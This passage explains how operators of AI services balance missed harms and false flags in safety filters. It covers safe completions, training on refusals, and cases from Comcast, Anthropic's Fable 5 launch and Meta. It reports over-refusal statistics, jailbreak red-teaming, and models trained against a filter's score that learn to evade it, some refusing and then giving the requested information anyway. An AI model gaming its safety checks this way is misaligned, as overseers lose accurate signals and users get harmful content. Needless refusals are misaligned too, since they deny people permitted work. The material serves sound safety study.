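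Fallback makes each false flag less harmful but doesn't reduce the number of false flags. Using a less capable model, as with Claude Fable 5's biology requests, makes sense when the danger comes from what the stronger model knows. On the paracetamol question, a weaker model would be more likely to get the limit wrong, so the operator should send the request to a better one. The router in OpenAI's GPT-5 system can do this because it chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation. OpenAI keeps training the router on signals such as users switching models and measured correctness. Expert verdicts on misrouted requests could be another signal.

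Verified access lets an operator relax the safeguards for a toxicologist without relaxing them for everyone. OpenAI has such programmes for biology and cybersecurity. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to selected institutions that have a service agreement, and the company considers their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause "high friction for some researchers". Applicants using its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* form describe their organisation and what they plan to do. A self-employed researcher may have trouble meeting such conditions, even if the work is harmless.

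Verification doesn't remove all obstacles. Under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, members must still follow the usage policies, and an OpenAI troubleshooting page covers account-security requirements, failed verification and unexpected safety messages.

An operator can also use account information to tighten the safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter setting for accounts the company considers higher-risk, under which the model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests. This should reduce missed content where it is most likely, but an account that OpenAI has wrongly classified as risky will get more refusals on borderline requests. The company expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and said they could slow or stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

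### Rewriting a flagged answer

A service can also repair a flagged answer before the user sees it. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes an iPhone app whose chatbot coaches people to exercise more. General-purpose filters don't cover risks specific to coaching, such as encouraging someone to run on an injured knee, so the team wrote its own harm categories.

The researchers drafted the categories from earlier work and exercise guidelines, then interviewed four people: a doctoral candidate in clinical psychology, a former health coach, a manager who had trained coaches for clinical trials and a project manager who had tested mental health chatbots for safety. The experts described risky situations with real clients and how a chatbot ought to respond. Their advice shaped the criteria for five categories:

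- bodily harm or overexertion;
- body image and eating disorders;
- mental health;
- motivation based on guilt or low self-worth;
- inaccurate advice, or advice beyond the coach's competence.

For each category, a language model with written criteria and examples decides whether a message is harmful and gives a reason. If it finds harm in any category, a second prompt rewrites the message, using the reasons and the conversation so far. An answer about medicine doses would probably fall under the last category, and the rewrite might refer the user to a pharmacist.

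Ten outside researchers wrote a test set of 100 examples, half of them meant to be harmful. The filters caught 96% of the harmful examples, with a precision of 78%. The team then found that seven examples labelled safe were harmful. With those labels corrected, the filters caught 97% with a precision of 90%, so the labelling errors had made them look considerably worse than they were.

The team also put every harmful message through the rewriting step and then through the filters. On average over ten runs, the filters still classified 1.15% of the rewritten messages as harmful in the tuning set and 0.18% in the corrected test set. The lower figure corresponds to one message in one run.

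Those percentages almost certainly overstate the safety of the rewritten messages. The rewriting prompt includes the filters' reasons, so the rewrite can remove exactly what the filters flagged, and the same filters then check the result. A harm they don't detect would count as repaired. In the live app, the 3% of harmful messages that the filters miss would also be sent without rewriting, a larger gap than the 0.18%.

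False flags are common too. The corrected figures imply that the filters flagged about six of the 43 safe examples, or 14%. The team had chosen to favour recall, and many of the examples were hard. Jörke and colleagues could accept this rate because a false flag in Bloom only leads to an unnecessary rewrite, so the user still gets an answer, though perhaps a blander one.

### Training the generating model

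Rewriting fixes only one answer at a time, so the model can repeat the mistake. Developers can use expert verdicts in training in three main ways to prevent this.

The simplest method is to train on corrected answers. An expert rewrites the paracetamol answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce the corrected text in response to that request. A correction shows the model exactly what to do, but writing good answers takes experts a long time, so companies have models write most of them. For its o1 and o3 models, OpenAI had a model write answers after receiving the request and the safety rules. A second model with access to the rules discarded unsafe answers. OpenAI then removed the rules from the requests and trained on the remaining answers, so that the model would learn to apply the rules from memory.

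Choosing between two answers takes an expert less time than writing one. In the usual method, the operator trains a separate reward model to give each answer a score, such that

probability that the expert prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores two points higher than B, the predicted probability that the expert prefers A is 88%. The generating model then writes new answers, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimisation, a later method, adjusts the generating model without a reward model, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The model can learn fine distinctions from pairs, but a pair doesn't record why the expert preferred one answer. If the preferred answers are usually longer, the model may learn to write longer answers.

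The third way is to derive the reward from written rules. For dose questions, a grading model might score an answer on whether it states which group a dose limit applies to, warns about other products containing the same drug, and avoids describing how to take an overdose. When experts find a new kind of bad answer, they can add a check, and the grader can apply it to millions of practice answers. How well this works depends on how accurately the grader scores them.

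### Why training on refusals causes over-refusal

When experts uphold flags on a set of answers, developers can train the model to refuse the requests that produced them. This also teaches the model to associate refusal with harmless phrases, because most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help creating a fake testimonial video. Pairing it with a refusal teaches the model to associate refusal with fake testimonials, but also with "create a video" and "Can you help me".

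To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. A model with its original safety training removed refused 3.6% of these harmless versions. After training only on harmful requests and refusals, it refused all the harmless versions. It still refused 96% when GPT-4o reworded them so heavily that they lost several of the original details.

The standard precaution is to mix in ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 such examples with 248 harmless examples derived from the harmful requests.

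| | Before safety training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Harmless requests that look harmful, refused | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Harmful requests not refused | 86% | 1.4% | 8% |

The matched examples worked far better, although there were about 90 times fewer of them. But with them the model also refused fewer harmful requests, and it still refused most harmless requests that looked harmful. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so an answer without such a phrase wasn't necessarily dangerous. The effect may be weaker in large commercial models, which companies train on far more varied data.

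According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), the most straightforward remedy for over-refusal is to pair harmless requests that look harmful with real answers. A review queue is a good source of these pairs, since it yields one whenever an expert overturns a flag because the answer was fine. In training, the pairs can balance upheld flags on the same subject. If "paracetamol" appears in both groups, for example, the model has to learn what else differs between them.

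The wording of refusals in the training data also affects how often a model refuses safe requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split typical refusals into a stock sentence ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and the explanation after it, then trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on different parts. With both parts, the model answered only 39% of safe requests that resembled harmful ones. For example, it refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. With only the explanation, it answered 71%. It answered 80% when the explanations named the specific danger, and 66% when they referred vaguely to "such a request".

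Removing the stock sentence reduced safety only slightly. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. This result is another reason for operators to have experts record why an answer is dangerous, since the specific explanation can go straight into the training data.

### Safe completions

Even when a full answer would be dangerous, a partial answer is often better than a refusal. If someone asks how much paracetamol would be fatal, the assistant can decline to give a figure, explain that an overdose can damage the liver before any symptoms appear, and tell them how to get urgent help. OpenAI calls this approach safe completion.

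*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains why OpenAI adopted safe-completions for GPT-5. The company had trained an earlier model, o3, to judge the user's apparent intent and then either comply or refuse. The model gave full electrical details for igniting a firework compound from a distance when the request used neutral technical language, but refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious. The information was equally dangerous both times, so judging apparent intent gave the wrong result at least once.

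Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model first learns to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without operational details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. Suppose a detailed answer scores 1 for helpfulness but only 0.1 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general answer with safe alternatives scores 0.6 and 1. Their rewards are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the general answer. An answer with a safety score of zero earns nothing, however helpful it is.

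Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one with refusals and one with safe completions. On 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's rules rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal model's 30% of the time. The safe-completion model's mistakes were also less serious. It did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though the researchers think the additional failures were mostly minor.

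Yuan and colleagues also tested both models on 620 prompts related to biological risk. The safe-completion model was about as safe as the refusal-trained one, and its safe answers scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. On the same prompts, GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than o3, though those two models differ in many other ways. Automated graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

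Other developers are moving toward similar methods. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes growing research on explanations and safer alternatives, and proposes keeping the refusal while making the rest of the response more constructive.

Safe completions make both missed content and false flags harder to measure. A model that gives only safe generalities would score badly on the BioTIER biology test, which counts partial answers as failures to refuse. A vague answer to a legitimate question is close to a false flag, but a count of refusals won't include it.

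### OpenAI's result for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reduced both kinds of error, handling more unsafe requests safely and refusing fewer harmless ones. For harmful requests, the company measured the "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions don't violate OpenAI's policies. The test cases come from difficult real conversations that earlier models had handled poorly. For legitimate requests, the company measured helpfulness and found Astra less likely to refuse or to add excessive or judgmental caveats. It tested the model without filters, so the improvement comes from the model rather than from a change of threshold.

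The commentary *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* accepts the result and notes that only the "gore" category still has much room for improvement. Future models will therefore need harder tests.

The average over many subjects can improve on both kinds of error while some groups of users, such as biologists, face more refusals. In SecureBio's biology test, which included the filters, Astra refused more dangerous requests than GPT-5.6 Sol but also more harmless ones. OpenAI reports that Astra refused noticeably more often than earlier models on some of its own tests of biological knowledge. In cybersecurity, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol.

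### How a safer model lowers the filter's precision

Suppose training on expert verdicts cuts the generating model's violations in the shared example from 1,000 a day to 100. If the unchanged filter still catches 90% of violations and flags 1% of acceptable outputs, it produces 90 correct flags and 9,999 false ones a day. Its precision falls from about 8% to 0.9%, so experts find one violation in every 112 flags instead of one in every 12.

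The best threshold also changes. The table uses the two thresholds from the earlier comparison and assumes that blocking is automatic and that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false flag.

| | Cost with 1,000 violations | Cost with 100 violations |
|---|---:|---:|
| No filter | 99,000 | 9,900 |
| Lower threshold (90% recall, 1% false-flag rate) | 19,890 | 10,989 |
| Higher threshold (70% recall, 0.1% false-flag rate) | 30,699 | 3,970 |

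The lower threshold was the better choice before the training. Afterwards it is worse than no filter, and the higher threshold is clearly best.

Any probabilities the operator calculated from old verdicts are also out of date. If the training removed nine-tenths of violations at every score, a score that used to mean a 15% chance of a violation now means less than 2%. The operator needs fresh verdicts before setting a new threshold.

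The remaining violations may also be worse than the ones that disappeared. Training easily removes careless mistakes, such as giving an adult dose for a child, but is less effective against determined attackers. With 100 violations a day, the lower threshold becomes the better choice again if a miss is more than about 450 times as bad as a false flag. An operator might therefore raise the threshold for medicine doses but not for virology, where a miss can do far more harm.

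### Training against a filter's score

The calculation assumes that the filter still catches 90% of the remaining violations. The actual share can be much lower if the operator trained the model on the filter's own scores.

The filter's harm scores can be used as a reward for training the generating model, and they cost far less than expert verdicts. The model writes several answers to a request, the filter scores them, and training makes the answers with the lowest harm scores more likely. But an answer can score low either because it is harmless or because the filter fails to detect the harm, and training rewards both equally.

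*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) compared human labels with the verdicts of Jev, a filter that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers (11%) and never confidently flagged a harmless one. All its confident errors were therefore misses, which a model in training could learn to exploit.

They then trained two small language models with Jev's scores, and two other judges not used in the reward checked the answers. The researchers tracked how much harm Jev confidently passed and what share of all the remaining harm this made up.

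With Jev's probability as the reward, the amount fell in all 11 training runs. In the main run, it fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of answers to harmful requests. The share rose in most runs, because training was faster at removing harm that Jev could detect than harm it couldn't. Jev therefore became less useful for finding the remaining harm, even though the models became safer.

A cruder reward gave a worse result. It scored an answer 1 if Jev's probability of harm was below 50% and 0 otherwise, and the amount of confidently passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. The rise was statistically significant only on medical and mental health requests, where it was 5.2 and 6.7 points. One likely reason for the rise is that an answer with a 45% chance of being harmful gets the same reward as one with a 1% chance, so training does not favor the safer one. The success rate of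 attacks on HarmBench, a standard test of harmful requests, still fell from 29% to about 16%, so an operator relying on that test alone would have approved the model.

The open filter WildGuard also produced warning signs when it supplied the reward. In one of two runs, one of the outside judges found that harmful answers that the filter confidently passed rose from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the answers behind the increase began with a refusal and then gave the requested information anyway. The other outside judge missed nearly all of them, which is why Lee and colleagues recommend using at least two judges.

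Even two judges may not be enough, since automated judges tend to make the same mistakes. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the 30 harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed, compared with about three expected if their errors were independent. Two people then labelled 200 answers from late in training. Jev had confidently passed ten answers that they labelled harmful, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of the ten. The outside judges also made the opposite mistake, and overstated how much harm Jev had confidently passed by seven to nine times relative to the human labels. The human labels are uncertain too, because the two people often disagreed (kappa 0.21).

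Rewarding safety alone also made the models less helpful. Llama's answers beat those of the untrained version in only 23% and 34% of comparisons. Adding a reward for helpfulness on harmless requests raised these rates to 59% and 53%, while attacks succeeded at most 3.3% of the time. In some runs, the models still refused too many borderline requests.

An operator who trains on a filter's scores therefore needs a different judge for testing that never contributes to the reward. The operator also needs experts to review a random sample of the answers that the filter confidently passes. This matters most when the same filter also screens the live service. In the shared example, suppose such training reduces the violations the filter catches from 900 to 45, and those it misses from 100 to 55. The total falls to 100, but recall drops from 90% to 45%. An operator who looked only at the flags would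 see a 95% fall in violations and not know that most of the remaining ones now reach users.

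## How the balance has moved over time in deployed systems

A threshold that suits a service can become wrong within a few months, even if nobody changes the filter. Engineers call this drift. Users' requests change, for instance when an innocent word becomes slang for something else. The operator may rewrite the rule, so that flags that used to be correct become false. A more capable generating model may give dangerous help with a question that an older model could only answer vaguely. Attackers also learn which requests get through, which lowers recall.

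Even harmless drift can shift the balance toward false flags. Suppose a disease outbreak adds 20,000 innocent virology questions to the shared example's daily traffic, and the filter wrongly flags 20% of the answers. This adds 4,000 false flags a day and lowers precision from 8% to 6%, although the filter treats each question as it did before.

Operators usually adjust their filters while people are using them, so outsiders can rarely tell which change moved the balance. Comcast, Anthropic and Meta have each published figures for such filters, but none measured missed content and false flags equally well.

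### A television search filter

Comcast, an American cable company, handles nearly a million television searches a day. It keeps every programme in its catalogue, because some customer may want it, but tries to keep offensive programmes out of searches where they don't belong. *Content Moderation in TV Search* (Hande, Hamidian and Sundararajan, 2025) gives the example of a search for church songs that returns a documentary about church scandals.

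The filter uses a list of sensitive words, each with a score. It averages the scores of the listed words separately for the search, the result and the accompanying data, such as the programme's description. It flags the result if the search scores below a threshold and the result or its data scores above it. A customer who searches for a crude title can therefore still find it.

A small language model, Llama 3.1, then judges the flagged results, and the filter adjusts the score of each word:

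new score = α × old score + (1 − α) × (1 − V)

V is the average of the model's validation scores for a batch of results containing the word, and it is high when the model classifies the flags as false. The weight α sets how much of the old score is kept. If α is 0.8, a word's score is 0.7 and V is 0.9, the new score is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.58. A second batch with the same V lowers it to about 0.48, so with a threshold of 0.5, the word alone would no longer trigger a flag.

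If the language model was wrong about the word, the mistake is now harder to detect because fewer results containing the word reach the model. The word's score also depends on how often customers use it, so the score could rise again even if nobody has found any missed content.

Domain experts set the threshold by reviewing flagged results to find a reasonable boundary between acceptable and sensitive ones. Because they saw only flagged results, they could tell when the threshold was too low, but not when it was too high. An editorial team reviews every flagged result before Comcast takes any final action.

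Hande and colleagues report eight weeks of results.

| Week | Flagged results | Flags the language model confirmed | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2,948 | 168 | 6% |
| 2 | 3,154 | 230 | 7% |
| 3 | 4,148 | 171 | 4% |
| 4 | 3,603 | 211 | 6% |
| 5 | 3,546 | 216 | 6% |
| 6 | 3,135 | 234 | 7% |
| 7 | 2,958 | 213 | 7% |
| 8 | 2,510 | 371 | 15% |

Confirmed flags rose from 168 in the first week to 213 in the seventh, then jumped to 371 in the eighth. The adjusted scores may have finally taken effect, or customers may have searched for different things that week. It would take more weeks of data to tell.

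Even a lasting rise in confirmed flags would not show that recall had improved, because the number of inappropriate results might also have risen. If searches returned 400 inappropriate results in both the first and eighth weeks, recall would have risen from 42% to 93%. If the number grew from 400 to 1,000, perhaps because a new series had come out, recall would have fallen from 42% to 37% even though confirmed flags more than doubled.

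Hande and colleagues did not estimate how many inappropriate results the filter missed. They report F1 scores, but these add no information about misses because every value in their table is what the formula gives when recall is 100%. For the first week, 2 × 0.057 × 1 ÷ (0.057 + 1) is 0.11, the published figure.

The precision figures are uncertain too, because the language model that confirmed the flags also supplied the feedback for the scores. Over time, such a filter's flags come to match the model's judgments, whether or not those judgments are right. Blind expert review of a few hundred of the 26,002 flags would have been a better test. Still, the filter almost certainly found problems that nobody had reported, since customers had reported only a handful over the same length of time.

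### Fable 5's launch and the July filter

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters that it considered stricter than ideal. When the filters flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and promised to reduce false flags as quickly as it could.

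Anthropic made the biology filter broad because its models had become more capable. Earlier Claude filters had blocked only a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough. In one test, models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a harmless virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Models of Fable 5's class beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, so a question that was safe to pass to an older model might no longer be safe.

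Before launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the filters without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test. One of Anthropic's partners found that Fable 5 complied with none of its single-message requests for help with cyberattacks. These results suggest that the filters were hard to defeat, but red-team tests don't measure the miss rate in ordinary use.

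Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to models of this class, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days. It said it would not train new Claude models on the data and would log each time a person viewed it. The stated purposes were to detect new attacks, including those spread over many requests, and to find false flags. Keeping unflagged traffic also makes it possible to audit a sample of it. The 30-day limit still makes long comparisons difficult, because by August the company should have deleted nearly all of June's traffic and could no longer rescore it under new rules.

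One launch filter caused a separate dispute. It limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models without notifying the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to the business magazine Fortune (2026). Within two days the company had apologised and promised to make these fallbacks visible. In a statement that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Anthropic explained that a visible filter has to be robust because people can probe it, while an invisible one can be narrower and cause "very few false positives". *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a further part of the statement, in which the company warned that visible filters would mean more false flags until it had improved them.

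If Anthropic is right, secrecy lets an operator keep the same recall with fewer false flags. But users can't report false flags they don't know about, so nobody outside the company could have checked how many there were.

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning of the Amazon report, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. The model returned on 1 July with a retrained cybersecurity filter. Anthropic says the new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledges that it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company gave no figure for the increase in false flags. The 99% is recall on a single technique that Anthropic already knew about, so it doesn't measure how well the filter catches other harmful requests.

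If the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, as Anthropic maintained, programmers put up with more false flags for a small direct gain in safety. The change may still have been worth making, because the model was off the market and the company was working with the government to resolve the matter.

### The biology rewrite and the September changes

The new biology filter followed in early August. It was retrained on the rewritten rules, which experts had commented on, and it cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic also checked that the filter would "generally" still trigger on harmful content and dual-use research, but published no miss rate for either version.

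When fallbacks fall by 85%, missed content can rise sharply or not at all. Suppose the old filter caused 1,000 fallbacks, 20 of them for harmful requests, and the new filter causes 150 on the same requests. The 850 requests that no longer trigger a fallback may all be harmless, or they may include 17 of the 20 harmful ones.

| | Old filter | New filter, harmless requests released | New filter, both kinds released equally |
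|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fallbacks | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |
| Harmful requests caught | 20 | 20 | 3 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 980 | 130 | 147 |
| Precision | 2% | 13% | 2% |
| Harmful requests newly missed | – | 0 | 17 |

Users would hardly notice the difference between the last two columns, because false flags fall by 87% in one and 85% in the other. Experts could detect the difference by reviewing some of the 850 requests that only the old filter flagged. If 17 of those were harmful, a random sample of 200 would contain four of them on average, with only about a 1% chance of containing none.

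The real change was probably much closer to the middle column. Anthropic rewrote the rules to exempt particular harmless uses rather than just raising the threshold, and requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to fall back. The word "generally" leaves room for some new misses, and even a few matter when the risk is catastrophic.

Anthropic described the 85% drop differently in August and September. In August, it was the drop in all biology-related fallbacks, which included both correct and false flags. In September, Anthropic wrote that the filters fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, which covers only false flags on one group of questions. Both could be true if such questions caused nearly all the fallbacks at launch. But the September figure is almost irrelevant to a research biologist, because research requests still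 went to a weaker model.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filters. Part of this reduction came from a rule change that allowed Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities. The rule still barred it from searching compiled programs, a practice Anthropic considers more typical of attackers, who often lack the source code.

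A rule change can make a filter look more accurate than it is. Suppose there used to be 100 interventions, 30 of them on source-code searches. Allowing those searches removes 30 interventions without making the filter any more accurate. If the total fell to 40, a drop of 60%, the other interventions would have fallen from 70 to 40, a drop of only 43%. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the actual split.

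Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes tests for both errors in this release. To check for missed content, the company ran the filters on a set of harmful cybersecurity examples, and the filters scored at the top of the scale. To check for false flags, it sampled real cybersecurity traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's filters blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than the filters for Opus 5, a less capable model for which Anthropic uses a narrower safety margin.

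These tests make it unlikely that Anthropic cut interventions simply by letting harmful requests of all kinds through. They are less useful for detecting a small loss of recall, because a filter that already catches everything in a test set can get worse on real attacks without its test score falling, and attackers in September may not have resembled the test examples. The measure of false flags also depends on a language model's judgement of what counts as defensive, much as Comcast's did.

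By the end of the year, the filters were narrower than before but still broad. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, with expanded programmes for verified professionals. Anthropic warns users of every Fable model to expect "high fallback rates" even on routine cybersecurity tasks, and advises against using the models for professional biology research.

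Anthropic's billing roughly indicates which filters it trusts. When a filter blocks a request before any answer appears, the company charges for it if the category is biology, language-model development or attempts to copy the model, where it reports the lowest false-positive rates. It does not charge for blocked cybersecurity requests, so security professionals probably still had the least accurate filter.

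Review arrangements are also changing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 30-day retention as the default, but eligible businesses can use the model without it. Under a new system that Anthropic is introducing in phases, these customers will store the data on their own cloud infrastructure and, by default, do any human review themselves. A bank that reviews its own staff's requests knows whether a penetration test was authorized, which an outside expert often can't tell from the transcript. But the bank would also be judging its own employees, and Anthropic may receive fewer verdicts to use in correcting the filter.

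### The dispute over starting broad

Anthropic started with a broad filter because it estimated that holding Fable 5 back until the biology filter was more precise would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the majority who never ask about viruses or exploits. The company also argued that a false flag is frustrating, while misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Users whose requests were flagged still got an answer from Opus.

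Another reason to start with a broad filter is that experts review only flagged outputs. They see a broad filter's false flags and can use them to narrow it, whereas a narrow filter's misses stay hidden in the unflagged traffic, and some will have done harm before anyone finds them.

Security professionals objected almost at once. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the cybersecurity training organisation SANS Institute, told the trade magazine CSO that in his first tests Fable 5 had passed routine defensive work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. CSO noted that if wider testing gave the same result, the filters might be detecting the subject of a request rather than whether it was malicious. Lee's account covers one person's initial use, but it is consistent with Anthropic's later warning about high fallback rates on routine tasks.

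Biology users had a similar complaint. The news site Silicon Canals pointed out that a model marketed for scientific research could not explain what a prion is without handing the question to a weaker one. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the over-blocking had become a running joke and some users had had sessions stop mid-task.

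Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, who said his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. A company that loses customers this way has a reason to loosen its filters, whether or not it has measured what they miss.

Anthropic mostly accepted the complaints. It told Axios in June that it had begun conservatively and was working to improve, and it promised biology researchers separate access to the less restricted Mythos 5. It argued that the false flags were worth accepting for an earlier release, but did not claim that they were rare among specialists.

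Events supported part of Anthropic's case. Everyday biology questions began to get through about two months after launch, which is consistent with the delay Anthropic had wanted to spare other users, though those users still lost almost three weeks to the suspension. The critics were right that professional biologists would bear the burden. At the end of the year, those without a place in the verification programme were still waiting for the filter to be narrowed for their work. It is unclear how much harm the filter's extra breadth prevented, because Anthropic's announcements give no count of dangerous requests that the broad filter stopped and a narrower one would have passed.

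### Meta's cut in automated removals

Meta loosened its filters on a far larger scale. In January 2025 it announced that it would stop automatically searching Facebook and Instagram for less severe violations and would rely on user reports instead. It would focus its filters on illegal and severe content, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud, and would require a higher level of confidence before they removed a post.

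Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, acknowledged that reducing such mistakes would also mean "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

Meta's integrity report for the first quarter of 2025 has figures for both missed content and false flags. The rows on content give its prevalence, or share of all views on Facebook.

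| | Last quarter of 2024 | First quarter of 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Enforcement mistakes in the US | – | about 50% fewer |
| Bullying and harassment | 0.06–0.07% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content | 0.06–0.07% | about 0.09% |

Meta estimates prevalence from a sample of views, whether or not a filter flagged the posts, so its estimates include missed content. The prevalence of violent content rose by 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points, or 200,000 to 300,000 more views for every billion. Meta attributed the rise partly to a surge of sharing in March and partly to its own efforts to reduce mistakes. It found little change in most other categories.

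Prevalence can change even when a filter's recall does not. If people post more violent videos, prevalence rises even when the filter catches the same share of them. Narrower rules can lower it. Meta narrowed its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025, and posts that the new rules allow no longer count as violations, however many people see them. The figures for hateful content before and after that change therefore measure different things.

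The 50% fall in mistakes also needs careful interpretation, because a platform can halve its mistakes just by removing half as much. For example, a platform that removes a million posts with 85% precision makes 150,000 mistakes. If it removes only 500,000 with the same precision, mistakes fall to 75,000, but correct removals also fall, from 850,000 to 425,000.

Later figures suggest that Meta's precision improved somewhat. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so fewer than 10% and 13% were mistakes. Kaplan had earlier estimated that 10–20% were mistakes. The estimates may use different methods, and they overlap enough that the improvement could be anything from slight to large.

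Facebook's recall was 52% in the European reports that Trujillo and colleagues collected. Those were the first reports in that format, so we can't tell from them whether recall was higher before the change.

### How quickly filters tighten and loosen

Anthropic was much faster to tighten Fable 5's filters than to loosen them. It announced the stricter cybersecurity filter 18 days after the government acted on the Amazon report. Complaints about false flags began at launch, but Anthropic loosened the biology filter only after about eight weeks and the cybersecurity filter after twelve.

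This is plausibly because one researcher can demonstrate a miss, and a government or newspaper can react to it the same day. False flags are scattered over thousands of users who each lose a few minutes, and no single one justifies retraining a filter. Anthropic's procedures reflect this difference. Users can report a false flag with a feedback button, while for jailbreaks the company set up a team to watch for reports around the clock, opened a programme for security researchers to submit them, and promised to begin work on the most severe kind as soon as it had confirmed them.

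The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because training a filter to block one known technique is easier than training it to separate harmless from dangerous questions across all of biology. The government's order had also taken the product off the market, and without that unusual pressure the July change might have taken as long as the others.

Other cases went the opposite way. Anthropic dropped its hidden filter within two days, after concentrated public criticism, although critics objected to the secrecy more than to false flags. Meta loosened its filters on two huge platforms with one announcement, citing one or two mistakes in every ten removals. Comcast's formula lowers the score of any word that causes too many false flags, even if no customer has complained. The flag rate of Anthropic's filter for weapons-related requests also fell, from 0.38% to 0.05% between published versions.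 False flags can evidently lead to quick changes in a filter when someone counts them.

The trend in missed content is much less certain. Comcast never measured it, and Anthropic measured it mainly on prepared examples and known attacks. Only Meta tracked violating content in ordinary use before and after loosening its filters. It found more violent content afterwards and accepted that the loosening was part of the reason.
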